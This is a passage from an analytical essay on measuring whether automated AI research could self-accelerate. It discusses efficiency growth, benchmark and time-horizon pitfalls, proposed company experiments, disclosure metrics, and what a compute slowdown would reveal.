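Such a surge also lowers estimates of r, because it makes research effort grow faster. Suppose staff, experimental compute and efficiency all triple every year, so that r is 1. If spending on research agents averages 5 percent of the research budget while their computing power rises a hundredfold in six months, including them raises the continuous growth rate of research effort from 1.1 to about 1.5 a year and lowers r to 0.73. That figure is rough, because the calculation assumes steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns during unsteady growth as future work.

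A new training method can temporarily speed up efficiency growth. If efficiency normally triples every year and one discovery adds a tenfold gain spread over two years, efficiency grows about 9.5-fold a year during those two years, which is faster than the accelerating curve in its fifth year. Growth then falls back to threefold a year unless AI makes another discovery of that size. A few years of fast growth are therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration if most of the gain comes from one new method.

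Benchmarks cause errors in the opposite direction, since a model that already scores close to 100 percent can't show much further improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, in which the compute needed to score 50 percent on a benchmark falls steadily while the best possible score stays at 75 percent. Measured efficiency would keep rising, but AI would be no closer to solving the remaining problems.

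Time horizons have no maximum score, but they can accelerate even if research doesn't. Tadepalli cites a model by Ord in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. If that chance falls from 4 percent to 3, 2 and then 1 percent in successive years, the time horizon (the length of task the agent completes half the time) rises from 17 hours to 23, 35 and 69. The time horizon grows faster every year although the failure rate falls by the same amount each time, and it would become infinite if the failure rate reached zero.

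### The most valuable number

Tadepalli used his simulation to estimate which measurement would best resolve the question. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would eliminate 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would eliminate only 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

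The growth rate of research staff accounts for 11 percent by itself, and the growth rate of time horizons accounts for almost nothing. Time horizons matter little because AI takes over tasks fast enough in most of his draws, so the outcome usually depends on efficiency. Measuring time horizons more precisely would still help track capability, but it would hardly change his estimate of how likely an explosion is.

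With Tadepalli's central estimate of hiring, r reaches the threshold of 1 if inference efficiency grows about 2.4-fold a year. Twofold growth would make r 0.8, and fourfold growth would make it 1.6. His central estimate of efficiency growth, 2.5-fold a year, is too close to the threshold to show whether r is above or below 1.

Public prices are a poor measure of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, because they reflect much besides better algorithms. Their rate of decline also varies widely. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. An AI company could measure efficiency much better by counting the operations its own models need to complete a fixed set of research tasks.

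Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so we can't use his ranking to judge how valuable it would be to learn whether experiments limit progress.

### Experiments inside a company

The most direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. They suggest reducing the cost by using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

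The manager survey could test whether the two inputs are complements. Suppose managers expect 1.3 times the progress from doubling either input alone and twice the progress from doubling both. The inputs are then complements, because the separate gains multiply to only 1.69. If that product equaled the joint gain, the elasticity of substitution, σ, would be 1, and if it exceeded the joint gain, the inputs would be substitutes.

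However, the answers would have to be implausibly precise to tell the predictions apart. The table below uses the standard formula, with labor and experimental compute weighted equally and the supply of compute fixed.

| σ | Effort with twice the labor | With 100 times the labor | Experiments' share of cost with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 2.0x | 99% |
| 0.71 | 1.38x | 3.9x | 86% |
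| 0.83 | 1.40x | 6.0x | 72% |
| 1 | 1.41x | 10x | 50% |
| 2 | 1.46x | 30x | 9% |

No manager could tell a 1.38-fold gain from a 1.41-fold one. The survey would be more useful for finding out which input matters more. If doubling compute helped much more than doubling staff, compute would have a large weight, and r would need to be well above 1 for progress to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips.

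A large experiment with AI agents could tell the predictions apart. A company could give some teams 100 times as many agents as others, with the same number of chips for experiments. It would also have to vary the experimental compute, because duplicated work can look like a compute bottleneck. With a σ of 0.71 and no duplication, 100 times the labor makes progress about four times as fast. With a σ of 1 and a duplication parameter of 0.6, the result is almost the same. But if a team gets 100 times as much labor and experimental compute, progress becomes 100 times as fast in the first case and only 16 times as fast in the second.

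The company should repeat the test with larger target models, since Whitfill and Wu got conflicting results depending on whether they assumed that useful experiments must grow with frontier models. A fixed stock of chips will be a serious constraint if teams working on larger models need proportionally more compute for each useful experiment, but it will matter much less if small experiments remain just as informative. A short trial could underestimate what agents can achieve, because teams might need months to reorganize around them. It could also overestimate their long-run value if the agents quickly found the easy improvements and then stalled.

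Another experiment would measure the feedback from better AI. When a new model is ready, the company could give it to a random half of its researchers while the rest keep the previous one. If the gain in research output for each point of capability rises from one release to the next, the feedback is getting stronger. Finding enough participants could be hard. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration puts the threshold at 15 percent more research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If output typically varies between researchers by a factor of about 1.6, detecting a 15 percent difference takes around 200 people in each group. Letting each researcher use both models at different times would reduce that number.

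A company could also test whether efficiency gains depend on scale by training models with last year's methods and this year's methods at several compute budgets. If the new methods need a quarter of the compute to match the old ones at every budget, they should keep working when compute stops growing. If they need half the compute on small runs but an eighth on large ones, some of the historical growth in efficiency came from larger budgets. Repeating the comparison every year at the same budget would show how fast efficiency grows without more training compute. This would remove one of the main confounders, though the effect of growing experimental compute and staff would remain.

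### What companies could publish

Companies already have much of the relevant data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Many concern human oversight, but five relate directly to how fast AI progresses.

| Metric | Result that suggests more automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Large, sustained falls | Larger training runs |
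| Staff surveys | Larger reported speed-ups | Enthusiasm for a new tool |
| Number of researchers | Falls | Less funding or a change of strategy |
| Split of compute between uses | More inference for internal research | Changes in customer demand |
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs or higher chip prices |

The last metric, compute's share of spending, is the easiest to calculate, but it can't distinguish the rival predictions. AI researchers and experiments both run on chips, so automation raises this share whichever view is right. It is more useful to measure spending on each separately. If a company uses far more AI labor and experiments' share of the total keeps rising, this supports complementarity. If their share falls while progress stays fast, AI labor is probably replacing experiments.

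Companies may be unwilling to publish that split. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider it highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity to competitors. They suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. Because labs learn from one another, industry totals could also show acceleration that data from a single lab would miss. In Burtsev's model, two labs that each have a reproduction number of 0.8 could together reach 1.1 if enough of each lab's improvements also helped the other.

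The number of researchers is hard to interpret because human labor can become more valuable as AI improves, as long as people still do some essential part of the work. Companies might therefore keep hiring until shortly before full automation. If AI then learned the last task holding research back, such as choosing the research direction, progress could speed up dramatically while the automation metrics barely changed. A low growth rate alongside high automation is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

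Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their productivity to investors and to understate automation to regulators. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that independent organizations collect some of the data with a standard method, which would also make companies easier to compare.

### What a slowdown in compute would show

A shortage of chips or power could provide a natural experiment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models time horizons as the product of training compute and better algorithms, and assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Under these assumptions, if growth in compute halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

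At the opposite extreme, algorithms keep improving at the same rate however slowly compute grows. Tadepalli uses growth rates of about 4.5-fold a year for training compute and 3.5-fold for algorithms. At those rates, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by only 27 percent. A doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to 180 days, compared with 262 days if compute were the only input. If horizons still doubled every 131 days or faster after compute growth halved, algorithmic progress would have to have accelerated enough to make up for the missing compute, which would be good evidence of strong feedback from AI.

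The difference is large enough to measure if METR or someone else has tasks that are long enough. But the result would be informative only if companies kept hiring. If a shortage of money halved the growth of both staff and chips, time horizons would grow half as fast even if human researchers contributed a great deal to algorithms. A shortage of electricity would therefore be a better test than a fall in investment. The shortage would have to last much longer than it takes to train and release a model, because new models would still benefit from research done before the slowdown.

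OpenAI's projections, as reported in 2025, had its compute growing at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Given those projections, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, while the simple trend reaches that point in 2029. If compute slowed as projected and AI still reached that point around 2029, the assumption that compute alone drives algorithmic progress would probably be wrong. The forecast itself isn't evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because the model rules one out by assumption.
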